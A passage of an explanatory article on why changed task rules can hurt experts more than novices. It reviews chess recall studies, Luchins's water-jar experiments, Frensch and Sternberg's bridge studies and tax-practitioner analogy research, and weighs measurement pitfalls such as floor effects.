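# When Changed Rules Hurt Experts More Than Novices

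## What experts can lose when a task changes

Researchers in the psychology of expertise have reported several cases in which a change to the rules of a task hurt experts more than novices. In the best-known case, bridge experts had more trouble than beginners when the game's underlying rules changed, though they still played the changed game better. Experts know nearly everything novices know and much more, so it is not obvious how the extra knowledge could make a change harder to handle. The same question comes up for AI systems trained for one kind of work.

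Psychologists have had reasons to expect expertise to make people either less flexible or more so. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, trace the pessimistic view to research on creativity and skill learning. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, for instance, counted rigidity among the drawbacks of expertise because experts can settle so firmly into one way of doing things that they struggle to see another. Research on experts suggests the opposite. Experts have more methods to choose from and notice finer details of a situation, so they should be harder to trap in a routine. Bilalić and colleagues found little evidence that could decide between these views, and what they found did not convince them.

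### Surface change and deep change

How much experts lose depends largely on what changes. Suppose that in a card game where each player lays down one card and the highest card wins the round, the manufacturer replaces the hearts and spades with stars and moons. Players have to get used to new pictures and names, but every plan that worked before still works. A surface change like this alters how a task looks or what its parts are called, but leaves the working strategies intact.

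Now suppose the cards keep their old pictures but the lowest card wins. A player who saves high cards for the end of the hand, which used to be good play, will lose with them. A deep change like this alters the rules that decide which strategies work. Whether it should hurt an expert more than a beginner depends on what the expert has learned through practice.

### What practice builds

One thing experts can lose is the use of a stock of familiar patterns. The classic evidence for such a stock comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed positions from real games to a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Of about 25 pieces, the master placed some 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon attributed the difference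 to chunks, groups of pieces that a player recognises and remembers as single units. They argued that short-term memory holds only about five items, but if each item is a chunk of four or five pieces, a master can remember the positions of twenty or more pieces.

They then scrambled the pieces at random, and the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse on the scrambled boards than the beginner had done on the real ones. Textbook writers took this to mean that an expert's memory is no better than anyone else's once the material loses its structure, though three players are weak evidence for so general a claim. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) gathered 13 experiments of this kind. The strongest players beat the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's own, but the lead was small. An extra 400 points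 on the Elo scale, the usual rating of chess strength, went with about one more piece recalled on a scrambled board and about five more on a real one.

The same holds outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts outdid novices on scrambled material in 49 of 55 experiments, which covered music, computer programming and sport as well as games. The correlation between expertise and recall was .41, or .29 after they corrected for weak results being published less often. They attribute the experts' advantage to the few familiar groups that appear by chance even on a scrambled board, since a person who knows more groups will spot more of them.

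Scrambling removes the patterns, whereas a deep change leaves them visible but alters what they are good for. Chase and Simon thought it quite accurate for a master to speak of "seeing" the right move, because fast recognition has replaced slow reasoning. If the pieces now capture in a new way, a familiar formation may still bring to mind the move that used to go with it. That move may now be a blunder, and a beginner who doesn't recognize the formation has no such habit to unlearn.

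Practice also changes how people store rules. Someone learning to drive a car with a manual gearbox recites the steps: clutch down with the left foot, right foot off the gas, hand to the stick. A practised driver changes gear without being aware of what either foot is doing. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review of research on training, describes this shift using the psychologist John Anderson's theory of skill. In this theory, facts that a learner can put into words become rules of the form "in this situation, do that", which the person applies automatically and can no longer inspect. A proceduralised rule is one that someone has practised until they can apply it without deliberately recalling it.

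In Anderson's theory, several such rules may fit a situation at once, and people tend to apply the more specific and stronger one. Rules grow stronger with use. After a deep change, the situation that triggers the old rule still arises, and the expert has used that rule for years but has never used the new one. The expert could therefore understand and state the new rule but still act on the old one.

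Negative transfer means that earlier learning makes performance on a new task worse than it would have been without that learning. Psychologists disagree about whether old skills really interfere in this way. In *Negative Transfer in the Learning of Typing Tasks*, Kershaw (2006) had 102 students type for one day on an ordinary keyboard and then for three days on one with r and o swapped, as well as f and y. On the first day with the new layout, they took about a second longer than before to hit a moved letter correctly. On the third day, they were still 0.4 seconds slower than on the ordinary keyboard. Fast typists took as long as slow ones to find the right key, but they more often struck the key where the letter used to be.

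We would expect those errors from a strong proceduralised rule. The slowing is weaker evidence, because Kershaw counted any fall from a typist's earlier performance as negative transfer, and a typist can be slower than before but still much faster than someone who has never typed. Showing that the old skill did harm overall would require comparing the typists with people who lacked it.

Experts also have schemas, which are organised bodies of knowledge about a domain, including how its parts relate. The National Research Council's *How Experts Differ from Novices* (2000) describes a study in which physicists and students sorted physics problems by how they would solve them. The students grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with a block on a slope, while the physicists grouped problems that called for the same principle, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects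 in them had nothing in common.

A schema of that kind should make surface changes easy for experts, because they don't rely on surface features. But it leaves them more exposed to deep changes. If energy were no longer conserved, the physicists would have to re-sort their problems, while the students could keep their pile of problems about blocks on slopes. However, someone who understands how the parts of a domain are related is also well placed to work out what else must change when one part does. The theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

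### Luchins's water jars

The standard demonstration that practice can blind people to a solution is older than the chess work. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a long series of experiments with arithmetic puzzles about water. In each puzzle, the solver is given the sizes of three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and has to measure out a stated amount. The same roundabout method solves each of the first five puzzles. The solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves B − A − 2C.

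The next two puzzles have a shortcut. In one of them, which the Japanese survey *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006) reprints, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20. The roundabout method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Bilalić and colleagues recount that over 80% of the participants missed the shorter method. Luchins called this effect Einstellung. In English it is usually called mental set, the tendency of a familiar solution to keep a person from finding a better one.

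One can doubt how much this shows, because sticking to a method that still works may be sensible. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that the roundabout method takes a practised person only a few seconds, so looking for a shortcut would probably take more time than it saved.

The next puzzle avoids this objection. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The roundabout method now gives 42, and only the shortcut, 28 − 3, gives the right answer. This is a small example of a deep change, because the strategy that had worked every time has stopped working and nothing in the puzzle's appearance shows it. In figures that Abraham and Edith Luchins published in 1959, 64% of the participants failed to solve it, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the practice puzzles. This is negative transfer in the strict sense, since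 the comparison is with people who never had the earlier learning. Shulman reports that it made little difference when the Luchinses gave people real jars and real liquid, hoping they would look at each problem afresh.

Later work suggests that the figure of 64% depends on the details. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, assigned 81 students at random to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice puzzles. Luchins had said that the number made no difference beyond the first. It made a large one:

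| Practice puzzles | Used the shortcut on both of the first two puzzles that allowed it | Solved the puzzle that required it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

After five practice puzzles, the number Luchins used, every student solved the puzzle that most of his participants had failed. The groups averaged only 13 or 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall pattern is clear enough. After one practice puzzle, most students overlooked a shortcut when they could solve the puzzle without it, but it took far more practice before many missed a shortcut they needed. Students also got faster with practice. Those with one practice puzzle spent 32 seconds on it, and those with forty spent 18 seconds on their last.

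Bilalić and colleagues argue against reading Luchins's result as a fact about experts, because nobody becomes an expert by solving five puzzles, or even forty. His participants had practised one method for a few minutes, whereas an expert has practised many methods for years and has met plenty of cases in which the usual one fails. Chess masters do show mental set, but it weakens as skill rises, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more practice simply means more rigidity.

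### What it means to lose more

People who say that a change hurts experts more than novices may mean any of three things. The test scores below are invented and out of 100, and in every row the novices fall from 50 to 45.

| Result | Experts before | Experts after | Novices after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger loss | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| Lost advantage | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Reversal | 90 | 35 | 45 |

In a larger loss, experts drop further than novices but may still perform better. Here experts lose 30 points and novices lose 5, which leaves experts 15 points ahead, so an expert would still be the better partner for the changed game. In a lost advantage, experts drop to about the level of novices, and their expertise is almost no help in the changed task. In a reversal, experts end up below novices, which suggests that their expertise now makes them perform worse.

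Experts can suffer a larger loss than novices without any interference from old habits, simply because part of what they knew is no longer useful. A chess master facing a scrambled board, for example, keeps only a small lead. Some interference may also be present, but if the knowledge that still helps outweighs it, it cannot be detected from the scores alone. Luchins's result, by contrast, was a reversal: 36% of the practised group solved the decisive puzzle, compared with 95% of the unpractised group.

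Whether experts lost more than novices can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage of the starting score. Suppose that experts fall from 90 to 72 and novices from 40 to 28. The experts lost more points (18 compared with 12), but the novices lost a larger percentage of their starting score (30% compared with 20%). Points are the better measure for someone who cares about the total amount of good work lost, while percentages are probably better for judging how much of a person's skill survives.

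The problem remains whether losses are measured in points or percentages, because a point at the bottom of a test's scale seldom means the same as a point at the top. If the experts still lead after the change and the novices have lost anything at all, stretching the low end of the scale far enough will always make the novices' loss look larger. If the experts have dropped to the novices' new level or below it, no amount of stretching can do this, because the experts' fall then includes the novices' entire fall and more. A lost advantage or a reversal is therefore much stronger evidence than a larger loss among experts who still lead.

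Comparing losses also creates a floor problem, because someone with little skill has little to lose. In Chase and Simon's chess study, all three players placed two or three pieces correctly on the scrambled boards, according to the National Research Council's summary. The master's score fell from 16, a loss of 13 or 14 pieces. The beginner's score fell from four, so it could not have dropped by more than four. The beginner's smaller loss therefore does not show that beginners have a more robust memory for chess.

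On some tests, guessing alone earns a score well above zero. With four answers to choose from, guessing averages 25%, so a novice who scores 30% owes only five points to skill. If a deep change wipes out that skill, the novice drops to 25%, which looks like a small loss in both points and percentage terms. An expert who falls from 90% to 60% on the same test seems to lose far more, but keeps 35 of the 65 points that skill had added, which is more than half.

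Researchers can avoid some of these problems. They can choose tasks on which novices do fairly well to begin with, or look at the kind of mistake people make, as Kershaw did, since a person who never learned the old layout has no reason to favour the old keys. The cleanest method is Crooks and McNeil's. They randomly assigned people to practise or not, and 95% of those without practice solved the decisive puzzle, so any harm from practice could show up as a lower success rate. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to play bridge for ten years, so studies of real experts have to compare people who took up a game or profession with people who did not. The two groups may differ in age, ability and interest as well as knowledge.

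## The bridge experiments of 1989 to 1992

In a 1989 chapter, the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg compared how expert and novice bridge players coped when the rules changed. They returned to the costs of expertise in chapters published in 1991 and 1992, and researchers still cite the work as evidence that expertise makes people inflexible. Later summaries of the work disagree on some points, including which rule Frensch and Sternberg changed.

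### How bridge works

Four people play bridge in two pairs, with partners facing each other across the table. Each player receives 13 of the 52 cards and plays one in each of 13 rounds, called tricks. The player who leads, or plays first, chooses the suit, and the others must play a card of that suit if they have one. The highest card of that suit wins the trick, unless someone who has run out of the suit plays a trump, a card from a suit that beats the others for that deal. The winner of each trick leads the next one.

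Before playing any cards, the players hold an auction. A bid of "four spades", for example, commits a pair to winning at least ten tricks (six plus the four named) with spades as trumps. The pair that bids highest must fulfil its bid or lose points. Because partners cannot see each other's cards during the auction, they also use bids to exchange information. Players commonly estimate the strength of a hand by counting four points for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack, and partners agree in advance what particular bids will indicate about strength and suits. Experienced pairs have many more of these agreements than beginners do.

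Bridge players plan around who will lead. A player who wants to start a particular suit usually has to win a trick first. Good players sometimes lose a trick on purpose to force an opponent to lead when leading is a disadvantage. Both plans rely on the rule that the winner of one trick leads to the next.

### The experiment

The details below come from later summaries by Sternberg and other researchers, not from the original chapters. According to Bilalić and colleagues, Frensch and Sternberg had experts and novices play a modified form of bridge against a computer. A computer was a sensible opponent because it can follow a new rule from the first deal. Human opponents would also have had to adapt, so each player's results would have depended partly on how well the others adapted.

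Sternberg (2006), in *The Nature of Creativity*, gives the fullest description of the results. Under the ordinary rules, the experts played better than the novices. A superficial change hurt both groups slightly, and both quickly recovered. A change to the deep structure of the game hurt the experts more than the novices at first, but the experts later recovered. Sternberg (2009), in *Domain-Generality Versus Domain-Specificity of Creativity*, repeats this account almost word for word.

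He doesn't say in either place how many players took part, how he and Frensch scored them, how large each group's loss was or how long the experts took to recover. The other summaries omit these details too. We therefore know which group lost more after the deep change, but not whether the difference was large enough to matter much at a bridge table.

Bilalić and colleagues describe the surface changes a little differently from Sternberg. They write that deep changes gave experts more trouble than novices, while perceptual changes impaired the novices more. They probably mean that a new appearance hurt novices more than it hurt experts, although their wording could also mean that it hurt novices more than a new rule did. Sternberg's account fits either reading, because he says only that both groups suffered slightly and doesn't compare them.

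If the new appearance did hurt novices more than experts, its effect was the opposite of the rule change, which hurt experts more. We would expect this if experts organise their knowledge of bridge by its principles and novices by its appearance, as the physicists and students did with physics problems.

### Which rule changed

Sternberg calls the deep change profound but doesn't identify it in these two accounts. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, writes that the new version of the game changed the bidding procedure, but the claim rests on that one sentence. In other retellings, the change concerned who leads to the next trick. Both could be true, since Bilalić and colleagues write of deep changes in the plural, but the summaries by Sternberg and by Bilalić and colleagues don't confirm either version.

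The two changes could hurt experts for different reasons. If the new procedure made all four players write down one secret bid at the same time, partners could no longer exchange information through a series of bids, and the experts' agreements would become nearly worthless. Novices would lose much less because they had few agreements to begin with. The experts' scores could therefore fall a long way even if old habits caused no mistakes.

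Suppose instead that the player of the lowest card leads to the next trick. An expert who wants the lead may win the current trick out of habit and so hand the lead to someone else. Here the old knowledge does active harm, as it did in Luchins's experiment. A novice who rarely plans for the lead would make this mistake less often. Either change would probably produce some of both effects.

A change to the bidding need not be deep. Renaming the bids would leave every strategy intact, but forbidding partners to bid more than once would disrupt some of them. If Wiley is right about the bidding, Sternberg's description of a deep-structural change in the rules suggests something closer to the second kind of change.

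### How far the experts fell

Experts still outperformed novices in the modified game, according to Bilalić and colleagues, who cite Frensch and Sternberg's 1991 chapter. The changes therefore hurt experts more than novices, but experts stayed ahead. Experts may have done worse than this suggests for the first few deals, since Sternberg says their trouble came at the beginning and an average over many deals could hide a short dip, though none of the summaries reports one.

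The literature can easily give readers the impression that novices outperformed experts in the bridge experiment. Wiley lists it among studies in which novices can outperform experts, although she says of its experts only that they had a harder time adapting. Experts really did do worse than novices in some of the other studies she lists, such as the research on accountants and a new tax law.

*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) cites the 1992 chapter for the claim that the more expert the bridge player, the harder it was to adapt to arbitrary rule changes. This leaves out the difference between surface and deep changes, the experts' recovery, and that they still played better than the novices. It also suggests that the difficulty rose steadily with skill, whereas Sternberg describes a comparison of two groups. Kilov uses the result to argue that human expertise is brittle, and that an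 AI system made of many specialised modules could therefore count as generally intelligent. Whether the experts' skill failed or only gave them a smaller lead matters a good deal to that argument.

Because the experts kept their lead, the floor problem also applies. The novices may have lost little because they had little to lose. This is a serious possibility in bridge because part of a novice's score comes from the cards. Aces win most of the tricks they are played to, whoever holds them, so even a poor player who bids cautiously will have some successes. A rule change that keeps the ace as the highest card doesn't remove that part of the score.

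The surface changes offer only limited help here. Suppose that novices have ten points of skill to lose. When the appearance changes, they lose eight points and the experts lose five. When a deep change is made, the novices lose all ten and the experts lose thirty. The novices suffer more from the surface change and less from the deep one, as Bilalić and colleagues seem to say, but their loss from the deep change is so small because of the floor: they had only ten points to lose.

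The pattern does rule out the simpler explanation that experts lose more after any change because they start with higher scores. To rule out a floor effect as well, we would need to know that novices lost clearly more from the surface change than from the deep one, which would show that their scores could have dropped further after the deep change. That is a less natural reading of what Bilalić and colleagues wrote, and Sternberg's remark that the surface change hurt both groups only slightly counts against it.

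The experts' recovery cannot settle the matter either. It shows that they could adapt with practice, but the novices were presumably practising the new game too. If the experts improved faster than the novices, their old knowledge was probably helping them learn, but if they improved more slowly, old habits may have been holding them back. Sternberg's summaries don't include the novices' results after the deep change, apart from their smaller initial loss.

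### Why experts might lose more

Sternberg's explanation is that experts use the game's structure more, and more deeply, than novices do, so they have more to rethink when it changes. He rightly introduces this with "presumably", since the results as he describes them do not test it.

Bilalić and colleagues offer a different explanation, also as conjecture, that the experts had automated their existing procedures and so found it hard to devise or use new ones. Wiley likewise points to highly proceduralised knowledge. Sternberg and Frensch (1992), in *On Being an Expert*, cite several of the classic studies of automatic performance, along with Luchins's water jars.

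Bilalić and colleagues summarise a theory by the psychologist Gordon Logan that helps explain how automatic performance could do damage. A beginner works out each answer by a slow general method, and each time memory stores a record of the situation and what the person did. When a similar situation comes up, the slow method and the retrieval of a stored answer run at the same time, and the person acts on whichever finishes first. The more records someone has, the more often retrieval finishes first, and after a deep change all of a bridge expert's records come from the old game.

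The two explanations predict different mistakes. If the experts mainly had to rethink their plans, they should have made errors where the new rule's consequences were hard to foresee, and extra time or a good explanation should have helped. If automatic habits were the cause, the experts should have made plays that were right under the old rule, even when they could state the new one, and most often when hurried. Unlike Kershaw's study of typists, the summaries don't describe what kinds of mistakes people made.

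### Costs and benefits

Sternberg and Frensch subtitled their 1992 chapter "A Cost-Benefit Analysis". The chapter begins with the benefits: people respect experts and seek them out, and some experts become rich or famous. Its reference list includes an unpublished 1989 manuscript of theirs whose title mentions only "the costs of expertise".

Automatic performance shows why the benefits and drawbacks of expertise are hard to separate. Bilalić and colleagues explain that automating part of a task saves time and frees attention for the rest. A bridge player who no longer has to think about how to count points can think about what the opponents hold. But an automatic response is hard to stop once it has begun, which is a problem when a familiar situation calls for an unfamiliar response.

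The experts did worse in the modified game than in ordinary bridge, so the change made their expertise less useful. But they still did better than the novices, which suggests that their expertise as a whole still helped them. To show that their automatic habits did harm, researchers would have to compare them with people who knew as much about bridge but had never automated it, and such people are hard to find. Whether these habits are worth having also depends on how often the rules change and how long experts take to recover. If changes were rare and each led to only a few bad deals, years of better play would outweigh the losses.

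Sternberg draws a broader lesson about creativity from the experiment. He writes that because knowledge can help or hinder, people need to decide to use what they know. In the 2009 version he adds that whether expertise helps or harms creativity is largely a matter of attitude. The bridge experiment offers little support for this. It measured how well people played a card game under new rules, and none of the summaries mentions any measure of their attitudes or creativity. The lesson also fits poorly with the explanation from automatic habits, because deciding to be flexible may not prevent an old response from coming to mind before a player has thought about the new rule.

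### What bridge experts depend on

*Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts* (2025) gives a better idea of how much bridge experts rely on familiar structure, although it tested memory and not play under new rules. Psychologists at Tianjin Normal University recruited 52 experts and 55 laypeople and analysed results from 50 in each group. All the experts were at least National Masters in China, with ten or more years of play and more than 10,000 hours of training. The laypeople knew playing cards but not bridge.

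Bridge players usually sort their cards by suit, and from high to low within each suit. The researchers displayed hands of 13 cards in four columns, with the suits either sorted or mixed and the ranks either in order or not. In one task, participants saw a hand for five seconds and then tried to pick out its cards on a screen. Averaged over all arrangements, the experts recalled about 20 percentage points more of each hand than the laypeople.

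The order of the ranks did not detectably affect how much either group recalled. Mixing the suits hurt the experts more than the novices, but the experts still recalled more. They partly compensated for the missing structure by concentrating on the honours (ace, king, queen, jack and ten). When the suits were mixed, honours made up a larger share of the cards experts remembered than of the cards they had seen.

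In the other, harder task, participants studied 20 hands, did subtraction for a minute and then judged whether they had seen each of 15 hands before. On a score combining speed and accuracy, the experts beat the laypeople when the suits were sorted, but the groups did not differ reliably when the suits were mixed.

The same disruption caused experts a larger loss in one task and removed their advantage in the other. The difficulty of the recognition task may explain part of this difference. Even the experts did no better than chance at rejecting a hand that differed by a single honour from one they had studied, so their knowledge could do little to improve their scores.

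About a month later, 45 of the experts returned for a second experiment, which tested a nearly pure surface change. The researchers replaced the four suits with black stars, red squares, red triangles and black circles. They also replaced the honours with the numbers 1 to 5, each with its own point value, so that a 4 was worth four points, like an ace.

The researchers estimated that the new suit symbols lowered the experts' recall by 1 to 5 percentage points and the new honours by 1 to 4, while mixing the suits lowered it by 19 to 29. The experts remembered sorted hands better than mixed ones even when all the symbols were new, so the benefit of grouping by suit did not depend on familiar symbols. Recognition depended more on appearance. The new symbols made the experts worse at it, and when both suits and honours looked unfamiliar, sorting no longer gave them a detectable benefit.

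This agrees, at least for recall, with Sternberg's report that a superficial change hurt experts only slightly. The second experiment cannot show whether such a change hurts novices more, because it included no laypeople. Sorting by suit helps laypeople as well as experts, since the laypeople in the first experiment also remembered sorted hands better.

Mixing the suits is not a deep change either, because a player who picked up a mixed hand at the table could sort it in a few seconds and then play as before.

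## Tax practitioners and the rule they kept applying, 1991 to 1993

People who cite the bridge experiment often also cite a study of tax accountants. Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991), in *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning*, gave tax problems to students in introductory tax courses and to experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. They wanted to know how well each group could apply the reasoning from one decided case to a new problem, not what happens when the law changes. The result that made the study well known surprised them.

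### Reasoning from a decided case

Tax practitioners often have to reason from cases because the written law leaves gaps. Lewis (1996), in *Examination of the Effects of Experience and Missing Information on Tax Preparer Judgment*, gives the example of a "trade or business". Taxpayers can deduct the ordinary costs of running one, but neither the American tax code nor its regulations define the term precisely, so practitioners look to court decisions. In 1941, the Supreme Court decided the case of Eugene Higgins, who owned so many stocks, bonds and properties that he rented offices and hired staff to manage them. The Court ruled that looking after his securities was not a business, because he merely kept records and collected interest and dividends.

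In an invented problem, a client has inherited dozens of patents. She rents an office, pays a clerk to record the royalties, and wants to deduct the rent and wages as business expenses. Higgins held shares rather than patents, but the court's reasoning doesn't depend on that difference. Like Higgins, she only keeps records and collects income, so by that reasoning she is not running a business and cannot claim the deduction.

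*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) sets out the terms psychologists use for this. The decided case is the source, the new problem is the target, matching one to the other is mapping, and carrying the reasoning across is transfer. The hard part is picking out the feature the decision rested on, since any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. A day trader with an office full of staff looks more like Higgins than the patent owner does, but the trader constantly buys and sells for quick profits, which can count as a business.

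Marchant and colleagues used a different problem, which Wiley describes as involving a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The Higgins case would be similarly awkward for a practitioner, because office rent and wages are among the most routine deductions, and the ruling is a reason to refuse them.

### Help that hurt the experts

In the first experiment, participants read a decided case and then solved a new problem. The case was analogous to the problem for some participants but not for others, who showed how often people reached the answer without a useful case. Marchant and colleagues found limited transfer, and the rate did not differ between students and practitioners, despite the practitioners' years of experience. If a practised rule always blocked new reasoning, the practitioners should have done worse than the students.

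The next two experiments tried to increase transfer. One treatment changed how participants studied the case. People tend to use what they have learned better if they studied it in the way they will later need it, so it may help to work out why a court ruled as it did instead of just reading the ruling. The other treatment gave participants several analogous cases. Comparing two cases with the same reasoning but different details makes it easier to see what they have in common, and Schauer and Spellman note that such comparisons can help people learn the content of a field.

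In both experiments, the treatments increased transfer among the students, as Marchant and colleagues had intended, but reduced it among the practitioners.

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The direction is still informative. Unlike the comparison of losses in bridge, it doesn't depend on the scale, because stretching a scale can't turn a rise into a fall. The floor problem doesn't arise either, because the practitioners did worse than other practitioners who had not received the treatments.

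If practitioners and students would have performed equally without the treatments, as they did in the first experiment, the treated practitioners must have done worse than the treated students. That would be a reversal, and it agrees with Wiley's statement that the expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the information correctly. But the treated and untreated practitioners differed in the help they received, not in the law they had to apply.

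### Why help might hurt

Marchant and colleagues then reanalysed the practitioners' answers by level of experience. The less experienced practitioners had behaved as the researchers originally predicted, but the treatments had hurt the performance of the more experienced ones. The researchers concluded that the experienced practitioners had a highly proceduralised rule, which they applied without deliberately recalling it. The treatments had made this rule salient, and it then interfered with their reasoning about the case.

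The Higgins example shows how this could happen. An experienced practitioner has deducted office rent for hundreds of clients. If she reads the case once, she may simply take in the court's conclusion. If she has to study its facts closely, or read several cases about offices and wages, she keeps recalling how she normally treats those facts. By the time she reaches the patent owner, she already has the usual rule in mind, and she allows the deduction before considering the court's reason for refusing it. A student has no such habit, so extra study strengthens only what he learned from the case.

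Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, use John Anderson's theory of skill to explain how tax accountants could acquire such rules. They also warn against treating years in a job as a measure of expertise. Accountants often get little feedback on whether their judgments were right, so they can do the same work for a long time without getting much better at it. If the warning is right, the practitioners who did worst in 1991 may have been the most set in their habits but not the most skilled.

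Scarce feedback also casts doubt on the idea that the rule had become proceduralised, because Davis and Solomon think people are unlikely to get past consciously recalling facts without feedback. Routine deductions may be an exception, because practitioners claim them constantly and would probably hear if the tax authorities kept rejecting them.

In two experiments, the treatments affected students and practitioners differently. That result does not depend on the later analysis, but the explanation for it does and is therefore less certain. Marchant and colleagues had not predicted that the treatments would harm the more experienced practitioners. When researchers divide experts by years of work, rank or specialism after seeing a surprising result, at least one division is likely to show a difference by chance if they try enough of them. Someone could test the explanation by repeating the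 treatments with two kinds of case, one that refuses a familiar deduction and one that allows it. If a practised rule was to blame, the treatments should harm experienced practitioners only in the cases that refuse the deduction.

### Other reasons an expert might ignore a case

Experts may also rely less on analogies in general. Schauer and Spellman report some evidence for this, though they call the research far from extensive. They attribute it to experts knowing the principles of their field and being able to apply them directly. The decision in a famous British case about a bottle of ginger beer depended largely on the fact that the buyer could not have discovered the defect. A lawyer who knows this can apply the principle to a faulty car without comparing the car to ginger beer.

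A tax practitioner who already knows the general rule on deductions might likewise give little weight to one more case. This alone would not explain the 1991 result, because the practitioners in the first experiment used the case as much as the students did. But it could explain part of the result if close study gave experienced readers more reasons to think the case did not apply.

Whether that would be a mistake depends on the authority of the case. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* (Schauer, 2008) distinguishes analogy from precedent. Someone drawing an analogy chooses a helpful example from several candidates to make the best decision. A precedent binds people even if they think it was wrong. A practitioner who disregards a binding ruling has made an error, but one who is unpersuaded by a similar case may be exercising professional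 judgment.

Help can also harm experts by disturbing a good routine. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Some of them first read a list of everything visible in the picture, including signs irrelevant to the diagnosis. The list made trainee doctors more accurate, presumably by pointing out things they would have missed, but it made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate. Larrick and Feiler suggest that the experienced doctors already had a way of looking that led them to the relevant signs.

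As in the tax study, novices gained from the help and experts lost, but the explanations are almost opposite. The doctors seem to have done worse because the list drew them away from their usual routine, whereas Marchant and colleagues think their treatments pushed tax practitioners into their usual routine. We therefore cannot tell from a drop in scores alone which of these happened.

*Advice and Complexity in Tax Planning Judgments* (Pinto, 2010) reports another case in which help made tax professionals' work worse. Pinto had 85 experienced professionals from firms across Canada write estate tax plans. Some received a supervisor's advice before they started, some received it after drafting a plan, and some received none. Advice at the start improved plans for a complex task but worsened those for a simpler one. For the complex task, advice after the draft worked better than advice at the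 start. The harm seems to have come partly from professionals trying to fit parts of the advice into plans that didn't need them. This explanation doesn't require a conflict with an old rule, so it is worth ruling out before attributing the 1991 result to such a conflict.

### The experiments of 1993

The same four researchers soon published evidence that experienced professionals can transfer legal reasoning well. In the first of two studies, reported in *The Use of Analogy in Legal Argument* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1993), 63 graduate students and 38 experienced professionals read three tax cases and then resolved a problem. In the control condition, none was related to the problem. In the treatment condition, one case was unrelated, one resembled the problem only on the surface, and one shared only its structure. If the Higgins case were the problem, the day trader would be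 the surface match and the patent owner the structural one.

Both groups showed high rates of transfer from the structural match and almost none from the surface match. This result doesn't support the earlier finding that experts had trouble, and it counts against any general claim that experienced accountants cannot take in the reasoning of an unfamiliar case. But it doesn't refute the 1991 explanation, which predicts harm only when a case conflicts with a practised rule and something brings that rule to mind. The 1993 study was not designed to create such a conflict. Its students were also more advanced, which could have reduced any advantage the professionals had.

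Other tax research fits the 1993 result. Lewis describes an experiment by Lowe and colleagues in which 67 tax managers advised on whether a client should deduct golfing expenses. Managers with less than five years' experience gave different advice depending on whether the client had had too much or too little tax withheld that year, which has no bearing on whether golf is a business expense. The more experienced managers were unaffected. Lewis's own study found that experienced preparers were better at recognising which facts were relevant to a tax question, and they seemed to notice without a prompt when one was missing.

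In the second study of 1993, 128 professionals and 146 students read four cases, and the researchers varied how those cases had turned out. This time, the outcomes affected how much participants drew on both the surface match and the structural match. Transfer was greater when the structural match had ended the way participants predicted for the problem. Marchant and colleagues concluded that practical considerations override similarity in a field where people argue for a side.

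This suggests another possible reading of the 1991 experiments. If the court refused a deduction in the decided case, as Wiley's description implies, following the case would cost a client money. Practitioners who have spent years looking for arguments in their clients' favour have a reason to resist such a case that students lack. Studying it more closely would also give the practitioners more chances to find a way around it. This is speculation, but it would explain why the harm fell on the most experienced, even if no rule had become automatic.

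### How a decided case became a new tax law

Later writers have simplified the 1991 study, sometimes in ways that change what it is evidence for. Wiley stays closest to the original. She writes that the experts did worse at applying new information they had just read about a tax law. She leaves out the first experiment, in which the groups did not differ, and the fact that the experts did worse only when the researchers tried to help. She also refers to expert accountants in general, although the less experienced practitioners had responded as predicted.

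The psychologist Adam Grant, in his popular book *Originals* (2016), writes that expert accountants were "worse than novices at applying a new tax law". Grant describes the law itself as new, whereas in Wiley's version the information was new to the reader. The experiments did not compare people before and after a change in the law, though Grant's readers are likely to imagine that a legislature rewrote the tax code and that beginners coped better than veterans. Grant takes the example from the management scholar Erik Dane and concludes that as we gain knowledge, we become prisoners of our prototypes. Dane, in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), had argued that experts can avoid this inflexibility.

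In *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, Trinh (2019) reverses the explanation, saying that new rules interfered with the experts' reasoning while the students learned quickly. Marchant and colleagues blamed an old rule for interfering with new reasoning, and they reported how much people transferred, not how fast they learned. Spending more time on the new material should help if new rules confuse experts, but it may make things worse if an old rule is the problem, as seems to have happened with the senior practitioners.

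The experiments suggest that experienced staff may fall behind trainees when a ruling contradicts a familiar practice and they study it in a way that keeps reminding them of the old practice. Grant's version is broader and implies that an accounting firm's senior staff would fall behind its trainees after every tax reform. Accountants facing a real reform would also know that the law had changed, whereas someone reading a single decided case may have no reason to doubt the rule they have always used.

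## Tests in other fields and the challenge from chess masters, 1995 to 2008

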